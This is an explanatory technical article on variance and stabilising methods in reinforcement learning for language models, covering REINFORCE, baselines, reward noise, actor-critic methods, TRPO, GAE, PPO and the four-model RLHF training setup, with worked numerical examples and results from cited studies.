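# Reward variance and stabilising machinery in reinforcement learning for language models

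## Rewards, policy gradients and variance

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system acts, receives a score, called a reward, and is updated to make the actions that scored well more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a first phase in which the model learns to predict text. Training on prediction alone produces a model that continues a document plausibly, while rewards let developers train for a property of the whole answer, such as a correct final result, a program that passes its tests or a reply that people prefer.

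A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The product of these probabilities along a response is the probability of the whole response. Researchers call the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the policy. One round of training goes like this:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from a dataset.
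2. The policy samples one or more responses to each prompt. Each sampled response is a rollout.
3. A scorer gives each response a single number, the reward.
4. An optimiser changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

The scorer may be a reward model, a separate network that developers train on human comparisons of responses. It may instead be a program that checks a final answer or runs tests, in which case the score is a verifiable reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists a policy and a reward model as the minimum. Training usually also uses a frozen copy of the starting policy, and the most complex method Lambert covers adds a fourth model. Much of this extra machinery is there because step 4 relies on a noisy estimate.

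### The REINFORCE gradient

The optimiser needs the gradient of expected reward with respect to the parameters. It cannot compute this by differentiating the reward, because a response is a string of discrete tokens and the scorer may be an ordinary program. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) gives the standard solution, an update rule called REINFORCE.

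Write x for the prompt, y for a response, θ for the parameters, π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to y, and R(x, y) for the reward. For one prompt, the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ_y π(y|x) R(x, y)

Only π depends on θ, so the gradient is

∇J(θ) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) R(x, y)

This sum runs over every possible response, which is far too many to list. Nor is it yet an average that sampling could approximate, because ∇π is not a probability. The log-derivative identity repairs that. By the chain rule, ∇ log π = ∇π / π, and therefore ∇π = π ∇ log π. Substituting gives

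∇J(θ) = Σ_y π(y|x) R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

where E is the average over responses that the policy samples. A trainer can now draw a response, compute the gradient of its log-probability, multiply by the reward and use the result as an estimate of the policy gradient. Any single estimate may be far off, but the estimates average to the true gradient, which is what statisticians mean by "unbiased".

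For a language model, log π(y|x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so ordinary backpropagation can compute its gradient. The reward only multiplies this gradient. Lambert derives the gradient for episodes of many steps, where the model acts and an environment responds. The environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ, so training requires no model of the environment. However, credit assignment is coarse in this basic form, because one number multiplies the gradient of every token in the response, including tokens that had nothing to do with the outcome.

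### Baselines

If all rewards are positive, REINFORCE raises the probability of whatever it samples, and the policy improves only because better responses get a harder push. A baseline is a number b that the trainer subtracts from the reward first, so that the multiplier becomes R(x, y) − b. The expected gradient stays the same, as a short calculation shows:

E[ b ∇ log π(y|x) ] = b Σ_y π(y|x) ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x) = b ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

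The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof moves b outside the sum, which is valid only if b does not depend on the sampled response.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) meets that condition by computing the baseline for one response from a second, independently sampled response to the same prompt. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) applies the condition token by token. The baseline for a token can use the prompt, the tokens before it and even a reference solution that the policy never sees. It cannot use later tokens of the same response or that response's own reward, because both can depend on the token.

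Williams proved that baselines add no bias but found no analytical ground for preferring one to another. The variance supplies one. Let g stand for ∇ log π(y|x). *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) applies the standard argument to language models: the baseline does not affect the mean of the estimate, so minimising its variance means minimising E[ ‖g‖² (R − b)² ]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

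b* = E[ ‖g‖² R ] / E[ ‖g‖² ]

This is an average reward that gives more weight to responses with large log-probability gradients. Most trainers instead use the plain average, which is easier to estimate and which Choi and colleagues describe as near-optimal. The advantage is the reward minus the baseline, and it measures how much better the response did than expected.

### An example with two responses

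For example, a policy with one parameter θ might choose between two responses, A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and B with probability 1 − p. A earns a reward of 11 and B earns 10. The policy starts at θ = 0, where p = 0.5.

The expected reward is 11p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + p. The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the true gradient is 0.25 at p = 0.5. It is positive because A is the better response.

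REINFORCE estimates this gradient from a single sample. The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.5 for A and −p = −0.5 for B, so a sample of A gives the estimate 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 and a sample of B gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. Their average is 0.25, which is the exact gradient. But each estimate is at least twenty times the size of the gradient, and half the time the sign is wrong. The standard deviation is 5.25. Averaging N samples divides it by √N, so reducing it to the size of the gradient takes (5.25 / 0.25)² = 441 samples.

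If we subtract a baseline of 10.5 from each reward, a sample of A gives (11 − 10.5) × 0.5 = 0.25, and a sample of B gives (10 − 10.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. Either sample gives the exact gradient, so averaging over more samples would not improve the estimate.

The baseline of 10.5 equals the mean reward partly because the two actions are equally likely. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013) cites a formula for two actions, published by Peter Dayan in 1990, that weights each action's reward by the probability of the other action. Suppose training has raised the probability of A to 0.9. The mean reward is then 10.9, while Dayan's baseline is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.1. With a baseline of 10.1, a sample of either action again gives the true gradient, now 0.09. With 10.9, a sample of A gives 0.01 and a sample of B gives 0.81. The standard deviation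 is 0.24, so it takes about seven samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the true gradient, still far fewer than the 1,133 needed with no baseline.

### Noise in the score

So far each response has had a fixed reward. Suppose instead that the scorer is unsteady and adds to each score a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of the response. The estimate gains a new term, the error times the log-probability derivative. At p = 0.5 that derivative is always 0.5 in size, so the new term has standard deviation 0.5 and variance 0.25. The total variance of one estimate is

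(10.5 − b)² / 4 + 0.25

The baseline b appears only in the first part, so setting it to 10.5 removes that part and leaves the second unchanged. A baseline chosen without knowledge of the error cannot cancel it. The table gives how many samples it takes for the error of the average to fall to 0.25, the true gradient.

| Baseline | Estimate from A, exact score | Estimate from B, exact score | Samples needed, exact scores | Samples needed, noisy scores |
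|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | −5 | 441 | 445 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 (no error) | 4 |

Scoring noise hardly matters without a baseline, since it adds only 4 samples to 441, but it is the only remaining source of variance with the best baseline.

More data reduces the variance that reward noise adds to the gradient. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves for REINFORCE in general that independent, zero-mean reward noise leaves the gradient unbiased and adds a variance of at most a constant times σ²/K, where σ² is the noise variance and K is the number of rollouts. In the two-response case, the bound is 0.25/K, which equals the term above.

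They then ask how to use a fixed scoring budget. If doubling the resources spent on each score more than halves the noise variance, the bound favours fewer, more accurate scores. If the variance falls by less than half, it favours many noisier ones. This budget covers only scoring, so a trainer who must also spend resources generating every response has more reason to choose accuracy.

Averaging does not reduce systematic error. Suppose a reward model overrates B by 2 points, so that B appears to earn 12. The expected gradient becomes −0.25, which points in the wrong direction, and a larger batch only makes the estimate of it more precise. An error that adds the same amount to both responses' rewards is harmless because subtracting a baseline removes it.

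### Value functions, reference models and off-policy data

A value function gives the expected reward from a given point onward. For a language model, that point is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Before the first token, the value is the policy's mean reward on the prompt, and it then rises or falls as success becomes more or less likely. A value network, or critic, is trained to approximate this function. Even a poor critic leaves the gradient estimate unbiased when used as a baseline for the full observed reward, as Venkatraman and colleagues note, though it may make the estimate noisier.

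A reference model is a frozen copy of an earlier policy, usually the one training started from. Trainers measure the current policy's distance from it by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the current policy. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the example, raising the probability of A from 50% to 90% gives a divergence of about 0.37. A KL penalty discourages such movement, for instance by subtracting a multiple of the divergence from the reward.

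Data is on-policy when the responses are sampled from the policy being updated, as the derivation of REINFORCE assumes. It is off-policy when they come from a different distribution, such as the policy from a few updates earlier. Data becomes off-policy whenever a trainer takes several steps on one batch, and also when generation and training run in parallel and some responses take a long time to finish.

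The usual correction multiplies each sample by an importance weight, which is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. If the samples come from the even policy and the current policy chooses A 90% of the time, the weights are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With Dayan's baseline of 10.1, the two estimates change from 0.09 each to 0.162 and 0.018. Their average is still correct, but the variance is no longer zero. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method, clips these weights to limit each update.

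### What "variance" refers to

Papers on this subject use "variance" for at least four quantities: the spread of reward across responses to one prompt, random error in the score, the variance of the gradient estimate, and differences between whole training runs. These respond to different remedies, and a trainer would not want to remove the first.

Reward variance is the spread of true reward among the responses that the policy samples for one prompt. In the example it is 0.25, a standard deviation of half a point. Learning depends on this spread, because the gradient would vanish if A and B earned the same reward. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models that reason over images and text, proves that the expected improvement from a REINFORCE update has a lower bound proportional to the prompt's reward variance. It also links reward variance to noisier gradients once the trainer subtracts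 the mean reward. This analysis treats the mean as the baseline that minimises gradient variance, which is exactly true only in special cases, as the 90% example shows.

Score noise is the amount by which the reward would change if the scorer judged the same response again. A deterministic test suite has none, though it can be consistently wrong. A language model acting as judge usually has some. A log of rewards does not separate this noise from real differences in quality. In the noisy version of the example, the observed scores have a variance of 1.25, of which 0.25 reflects a real difference in quality. *Learning to Present* (2026), on training a model to make slide presentations, splits the observed score in the same way and treats learning as unreliable once noise exceeds the true spread. It combines many scoring components, which reduces the estimated noise of the total to about 0.03,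 a tenth of the noise in any single component judged by a language model. This estimate holds only if the components' errors are independent, and judges built on the same model may well make the same mistakes.

Gradient variance measures how much the estimated gradient changes from one sampled batch to the next. Because its size means little without comparison to the gradient itself, Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, divide it by the squared length of the true gradient. They computed this ratio exactly for a class of control systems and found that it typically grows as the policy approaches an optimum, sometimes without limit. The two-response policy without a baseline behaves the same way: the ratio rises from 441 at even odds, which equals the sample count, to 1,133 when A has probability 0.9 and about 10,100 at 0.99.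 Han and Yang studied REINFORCE without baselines on systems far simpler than a language model, so their result describes a mechanism, not a measurement of language-model training.

Prompts also contribute to gradient variance, since different prompts pull the parameters in different directions. Choi and colleagues write the variance as (W + mP)/B, where B is the number of responses in the batch, m is the number per prompt, W is the variance within prompts and P is the variance between them. For a fixed B, this is smallest when each prompt gets one response (m = 1). In their tests on OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model, eight responses per prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient than one, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains. Both settings used baselines computed beforehand from eight extra responses per prompt, which were not counted in B. In real training,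 sampling several responses to the same prompt is a common way to get a baseline.

Run-to-run variance is how much the final result changes when training is repeated with a different random seed. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a model to locate items on a computer screen, the seed determines which 8,000 prompts are used in training, their order, and the responses sampled from the policy. Three runs from the same checkpoint ended within 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points of one another, depending on the benchmark. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), on reinforcement learning for programming, reports standard deviations over three seeds of less than 0.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

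Scores can vary more between training seeds than between methods. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which takes its baseline from several responses to the same prompt, with a variant that shifts credit toward rarer correct solutions. It measures the share of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, that a 7-billion-parameter model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Plain GRPO scored 43.3%, 47.8% and 44.4% over three seeds. The variant scored 2.3 to 4.4 points higher at every seed, but its score of 46.7% at two of them was below the best GRPO run. Comparing one run of each method with different seeds could therefore have reversed the ranking. With a single attempt per problem, the variant scored higher at only one of the three seeds, the one used for the main experiment.

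Similar results had already appeared in simulated robotics. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and hyperparameters. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much that a statistical test put them in different distributions (p = 0.0016), even though the runs differed only in their random seeds.

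## 1992 to 2021: why deep reinforcement learning proved unstable

Between 1992 and 2017, researchers added three main parts to REINFORCE: a learned critic, a limit on the size of each update, and a rule for combining observed rewards with the critic's predictions. They developed these largely on simulated robots and video games, where an episode can have hundreds of steps. At each step t, the environment is in a state s_t, the policy samples an action a_t, and the environment returns a reward r_t. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token.

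### Actor-critic methods

Long episodes make REINFORCE noisier because the return mixes the effect of one action with the effects of all the actions before and after it (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, 2015). If a robot takes a good step and falls over ten steps later, the low return counts against the good step too.

Actor-critic methods train a value network V, the critic, alongside the policy, the actor. They then use the critic's prediction in place of the rewards that come later. In the simplest version, the trainer scores an action by

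δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

This is the reward received, plus the predicted value of the next state, minus the predicted value of the current state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Because δ_t covers a single step, it usually varies much less than a full return. But the critic now supplies part of the score as well as the baseline, so its errors bias the gradient. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance, because it can lead training to a poor policy, or prevent it from converging, even with unlimited data.

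### Why neural networks make it worse

In reinforcement learning the policy generates its own data, so every update also changes the states that appear in the next batch, whereas in supervised learning the dataset stays the same while the network changes.

The critic's target also moves, because the critic must predict the current policy's returns, which change whenever the policy does. The critic can also overfit the latest batch. Schulman and colleagues describe an extreme case in which it fits the batch so closely that every δ_t is zero, which makes the estimated policy gradient zero too. They therefore updated the policy before the critic in each round and limited how far the critic could move.

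A bad policy update also damages later data, whereas a bad step in supervised learning leaves the dataset intact. If an update ruins a walking robot's gait, the robot falls within a few steps, so the next batch consists mostly of falls and contains little data on walking from which to repair the policy.

It is hard to predict how far an update will move a neural network policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* compared a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units to one with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. Updates to the larger network moved the policy about 34 times as far on average, measured by KL divergence. With PPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the larger network ended with an average return of 61 and the smaller one with 2,790. The other settings stayed at their defaults, and a lower learning rate might have prevented the larger network's low return.

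### Trust regions

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derived a limit on how much a policy can change in one update. They started from an exact formula for the expected return J of a new policy π′:

J(π′) = J(π) + Σ_s ρ_π′(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A_π(s, a)

Here A_π(s, a) is the advantage of action a under the old policy π, and ρ_π′(s) is how often the new policy π′ visits state s, with later visits discounted. The trainer has data only from the old policy, so it does not know ρ_π′. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) replaces it with ρ_π, the visit frequencies of the old policy. The resulting approximation, L(π′), has the same value and gradient as the true return at π′ = π, so a small enough step that improves L also improves the return. But the gradient alone does not determine how small the step must be.

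Their main theorem leads to a bound that does:

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · max_s KL(π(·|s) ‖ π′(·|s)), with C = 4γM/(1 − γ)²

where M is the largest absolute advantage. The two sides are equal at π′ = π. If the trainer finds a policy that raises the right-hand side, the true return must therefore rise too. Repeating this would give a sequence of policies that never gets worse.

The guarantee is very cautious. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times M, so the penalty for even a tiny KL divergence exceeds what most updates could gain. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. In practice, TRPO maximises L subject to a fixed limit on the KL divergence, averaged over the visited states, and estimates the advantages from samples. These changes give up the strict guarantee, though the researchers found that returns still tended to rise steadily. *Learning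 Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) starts from a version of the bound to train language-model agents.

### Generalized advantage estimation

TRPO limits the step but leaves open how to estimate the advantages. The one-step score δ_t relies heavily on the critic, while the full return is noisy. Between them lies a family of estimates that use k observed rewards and then the critic's prediction for the rest:

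Â_t^(k) = δ_t + γδ_{t+1} + … + γ^(k−1) δ_{t+k−1}

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages all of these, with weight (1 − λ)λ^(k−1) on the k-step estimate. The sum simplifies to

Â_t = Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l δ_{t+l}

At λ = 0, the advantage estimate is δ_t. At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the discounted sum of observed rewards minus V(s_t). This is REINFORCE with the critic as a baseline, so a poor critic adds no bias.

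For example, a three-step episode has γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for success at the end. The critic predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the first action and 0.4 after the second. If the episode succeeds, the three δ values are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6. If the true chance of success is 0.5 both before and after the first action, that action's true advantage is 0, and the critic overrates the new state by 0.2.

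With λ = 0, the estimated advantage of the first action is 0.2 in every episode that passes through this state, so averaging over more episodes does not remove the error. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.5 in this episode and −0.5 in an episode that fails. The average is correct, but each estimate is far off. With λ = 0.95, the prediction of 0.7 still mostly cancels, and the critic's error of 0.2 adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the estimate.

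Setting λ slightly below 1 helps more in longer episodes. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.96, a δ 20 steps later has a weight of about 0.36, compared with 0.82 at λ = 1. GAE thus suppresses much of the noise from distant events while relying only lightly on the critic's estimates for the next few states.

Schulman and colleagues tested GAE with different values of λ, using TRPO for the policy updates. Values between 0.92 and 0.99 worked best for balancing a pole on a cart, averaged over 21 seeds. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99, averaged over nine seeds. But when the robot had to stand up from lying on its back, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well over five seeds, though a critic helped in both cases. The experiments measured how fast and how well the policies learned, not the variance of the gradient, so they support their explanation of GAE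 only indirectly.

### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO computes each update with a second-order method that requires a lot of computation. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted a method that used only first-order gradients and could still take several passes over each batch. Repeated passes reduce the amount of data needed, but with the plain policy gradient they often led to what the researchers called "destructively large policy updates".

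PPO uses the importance weight from off-policy correction, here for a single action:

w_t = π_θ(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t)

where π_old is the policy that collected the batch. The trainer then maximises

L_clip(θ) = E[ min( w_t Â_t, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ) ]

The clip function replaces any weight below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any weight above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2.

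Suppose the policy sampled an action with probability 0.50, and the first few gradient steps on the batch raised this probability to 0.65. The weight is now 0.65/0.50 = 1.3. If the estimated advantage is 2, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, which does not change when θ changes slightly, so this sample contributes no gradient.

If the advantage is −2 instead, the unclipped term is −2.6 and the clipped term is −2.4. The minimum is −2.6, so the gradient still pushes the probability down. PPO therefore stops a sample from pushing the probability further past the limit, but still lets it correct a move in the wrong direction.

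To test clipping, Schulman and colleagues trained policies on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39. That negative average came from one running task, HalfCheetah, where that version's policy ended up far worse than random.

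The results on 49 Atari video games were more mixed. PPO tended to learn faster, with the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, compared with 18 for ACER, an earlier actor-critic method. ACER tended to perform better at the end of training, with the highest average reward over the last 100 episodes in 28 games, compared with 19 for PPO.

### Seeds, reward scales and code bases

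By 2017 a trainer could choose among several such methods, and researchers usually compared them using a handful of runs each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* tested how reliable those comparisons were and found large run-to-run variance in the experiment described above, which used two groups of five seeds. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that this study and all the deep reinforcement learning papers it reviewed used five seeds or fewer in their comparisons.

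*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* also compared three published implementations of TRPO, using the same hyperparameters and five runs of each. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 1,939 with the original code, 834 with a second code base and 205 with a third. On Hopper, the third code base did best, with 2,828, and the second again did much worse than the original. A researcher who used the weakest implementation as a baseline could have reported a large improvement over TRPO without having a better algorithm.

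Reward scaling had a large effect too. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged but changes the size of the critic's targets and of the gradients. DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method, failed to learn on the HalfCheetah task when the multiplier was below 0.01. The effect differed between tasks and depended on whether the networks used layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network.

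The tests of code bases and reward scales measured sensitivity to design choices, that is, how much average results change when a setting changes. The seed test measured random variation between runs. None of these tests measured gradient variance.

### Which parts of PPO mattered

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked why PPO outperformed TRPO. They found nine details in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code divided rewards by a running standard deviation, normalised the observations, lowered the learning rate during training and initialised the networks in a particular way. None of this is specific to PPO, and researchers could add almost all of it to TRPO.

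They therefore tested each algorithm with and without these details, and also tested a version of PPO without clipping. Each figure in the table is the final reward averaged over at least 80 trained policies.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with code-level details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with code-level details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
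| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Hopper, the implementation details raised PPO's reward by 17% and TRPO's by 21%. Without them, the two algorithms differed by only about 5%. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beat standard PPO. That comparison somewhat favours TRPO, because the researchers searched for its best combination of details but ran PPO with the combination in its standard code.

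The last row seems to contradict the score of −0.39 that PPO received without clipping in 2017, but the main difference is probably the tuning. Schulman and colleagues kept the other hyperparameters fixed when they removed clipping in 2017, while Engstrom and colleagues searched for new ones and selected learning rates five to eight times lower than for standard PPO. Like clipping, small steps keep the policy close to the one that collected the data, so a low learning rate can partly replace clipping. Even then, the unclipped version scored clearly lower than standard PPO on Walker2d, though the confidence intervals overlapped on the other two tasks.

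The researchers also found that clipping did not keep the importance weights within its limits: the largest weights regularly exceeded 1 + ε. When training on a batch begins, the current policy equals the old one and every weight is 1, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, however large that step is. Once a weight passes the limit, its sample stops contributing to the gradient, but gradients from other samples can push the weight further. The KL divergence stayed small in well-tuned runs, but its course during training changed when the researchers removed the code-level details.

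The study compares average outcomes, and its confidence intervals reflect run-to-run variance. It identifies which components improved the final reward but cannot show whether they did so by reducing gradient variance.

### Conclusions from a few runs

Training eighty policies per result is unusual because most research groups lack the compute. According to Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. To measure the effect of using fewer runs, they trained five recent algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with two to three hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from each algorithm's 100 and computed the score that a paper would have reported.

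Papers on this benchmark usually reported the median score across games from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median needed about 50 to 100 runs. When they compared an algorithm with itself, using 100 runs on each side, apparent differences of 20% were still possible. Detecting a real 25% improvement took 25 runs.

Small samples also biased the median. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median changed by 0.03 points between 5 and 100 runs, over a third of its average lead over one competitor. Inconsistent scoring may also have made some published rankings wrong. The published results for one algorithm, CURL, used the best score reached during training, while those for a rival, DER, used the score at the end. DER came out ahead when both were scored the same way.

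The problem also appeared on Procgen, a set of 16 games on which most new methods extended PPO. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the probability that, on a randomly chosen game, a method would beat the one its inventors claimed to have improved on. Several of these probabilities were only 50 to 70%, and one was between 40 and 50%. To avoid the computation that hundreds of runs require, they recommended confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all scores and needs far fewer runs than the median. These tools measure run-to-run variance better but do not reduce it, and the study did not examine noise in rewards or gradients.

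### Early reinforcement learning for text

Researchers were already applying REINFORCE to translation, summarisation and image captioning in these years. A text model learned to predict the next word of a human-written sentence, but in use it had to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. The training loss also scored words one at a time, while the usual metrics, such as BLEU for translation, compare a whole output with reference texts. REINFORCE could optimise such a metric directly.

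Text generation was difficult for reinforcement learning because a model picks from thousands of words at every position. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) presents MIXER, which starts with a model trained on human text instead of a random policy, then gradually makes the model continue from more of its own predictions. MIXER beat three strong comparison methods when each model generated text greedily, always taking the most likely next word. It still needed an estimate of the average reward as a baseline, and poor estimates slowed its convergence.

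*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) removed the need to train a critic that keeps up with a changing policy. For each image, the model produces one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding. The greedy caption's reward is the baseline, so the update raises the probability of the sampled caption only if it scores higher than the greedy one. The baseline adds no bias because the greedy caption does not depend on the random sample, and computing it takes one extra forward pass. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) later reported better results with a different baseline that required no extra computation.

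Another way to reduce noise is to sample only part of the estimate. *Rao-Blackwellized Stochastic Gradients for Discrete Distributions* (2018) applies the Rao-Blackwell theorem, a classical result in statistics that replacing part of a random estimate with its exact average cannot increase the variance. Suppose one word has probability 0.9 and thousands of others share the remaining 0.1. A trainer can compute the contribution of the likely word exactly and sample only from the rest. The sampled part has a weight of 0.1, and the variance falls by a factor of at least ten. However, the trainer must score two choices instead of one, and in text generation each may need its own completed sentence.

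A less noisy gradient does not help much if the model never samples a better output. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argues that this was the main obstacle in translation. A pretrained translation model puts most of its probability on a few words at each position, so it rarely samples any others. If the best word has a probability of 0.001, it appears about once in 1,000 samples. REINFORCE raises the probability of sampled words that earn a reward, which can make the distribution even narrower. The researchers observed this narrowing both in simulations and in full-scale translation training. They suspected that the narrowing accounted for gains others had credited to learning from the reward.

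*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) tested that suspicion by changing the sampling temperature, which makes the distribution narrower or wider. All the policy-gradient variants generally narrowed the distribution, but the improvements in BLEU did not correspond to the amount of narrowing. For example, rescaling the rewards improved BLEU without narrowing the distribution more than ordinary policy-gradient training did. When the researchers adapted a model to a new kind of text, less exploration gave better translations, which they attributed to the model's unfamiliarity with the new data.

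## 2019 to 2023: PPO for language models and the models it adds

Metrics such as BLEU are a poor measure of what readers want from a text, so researchers at OpenAI began to train language models on human judgements instead. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) fitted a reward model to human comparisons, then used PPO to train the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to score well on it. When the reward model was fitted to 5,000 comparisons per task, people preferred the trained model's story continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

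*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions and to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, producing the InstructGPT models. The study's labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger.

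All three projects kept PPO's policy and critic and added a reward model and a reference model. A PPO run for a language model therefore normally uses four networks, and the critic, reward model and reference model may each be as large as the policy.

### One training step

| Model | Output | Usual starting point | Does PPO update it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responses and token probabilities | Language model fine-tuned on human examples | Yes |
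| Value network | Expected reward after each token | Copy of the reward model | Yes |
| Reward model | One score per response | Language model trained on human comparisons | No |
| Reference model | Token probabilities before PPO | Same model as the policy | No |

One step goes like this:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in the batch, one token at a time. The trainer stores the probability of every sampled token.
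2. The reward model processes each prompt with its finished response and outputs a score.
3. The reference model processes the same text and computes the probability it would have given each token.
4. The value network processes the text too and predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come.
5. The trainer subtracts a KL penalty at each token, adds the score at the last token and computes advantages with GAE.
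6. The policy and the value network process the text again, this time with gradients. The trainer updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective and fits the value network to the observed returns.

Step 1 takes a forward pass for every token, while steps 2 to 4 take one pass per model. In step 6, Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams went through each batch four times. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 responses into eight parts and used each part once. In both cases, every update after the first on each batch uses slightly off-policy data.

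For example, suppose a three-token response scores 1.5 and the KL coefficient is 0.05, as in the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues. The policy's log-probabilities exceed the reference model's by 0.4, −0.1 and 0.7. Multiplying by 0.05 gives penalties of 0.02, −0.005 and 0.035, so the three rewards are −0.02, 0.005 and 1.465. The value network predicts 1.0 before the first token, 1.2 after it and 1.1 after the second.

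The one-step scores δ are then 0.18, −0.095 and 0.365. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, which Stiennon and colleagues also used, the advantages are 0.42, 0.25 and 0.37. The second token gets the least credit because the expected reward fell after it. A trainer with no critic and a constant baseline of 1.0 could give every token the same advantage, 1.45 − 1.0 = 0.45. The critic lets the trainer assign different credit to different tokens even though the reward model scores only the whole response.

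Two of the projects added other training to the PPO phase. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons and retrained the reward model 19 times during PPO training. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made their models worse at several public language benchmarks, so they mixed in next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining data, with eight pretraining examples for each PPO response.

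### How many trained parameters the critic adds

A critic that is a separate model with the same architecture as the policy doubles the number of parameters that PPO trains. But researchers have also built critics much smaller than the policy, and one much larger.

In the design that adds the fewest parameters, the policy and the critic share all the layers of the language model, called the trunk, and the critic adds only a small output layer, called a value head. Ziegler and colleagues used a shared network, according to a later paper by Stiennon and colleagues. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used has 774 million weights and represents each token with 1,280 numbers, so a value head consisting of one linear layer would add about 1,280 weights.

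Stiennon and colleagues compared this shared-weight design with a separate value network of the same size as the policy. The separate network led to clearly higher reward but used more memory. They explain that with shared weights, updates meant for the critic can partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. A separate network can also start as a copy of the reward model, so the comparison may combine the benefits of separate weights and better initialisation. The comparison measured the reward model's score, not human preference.

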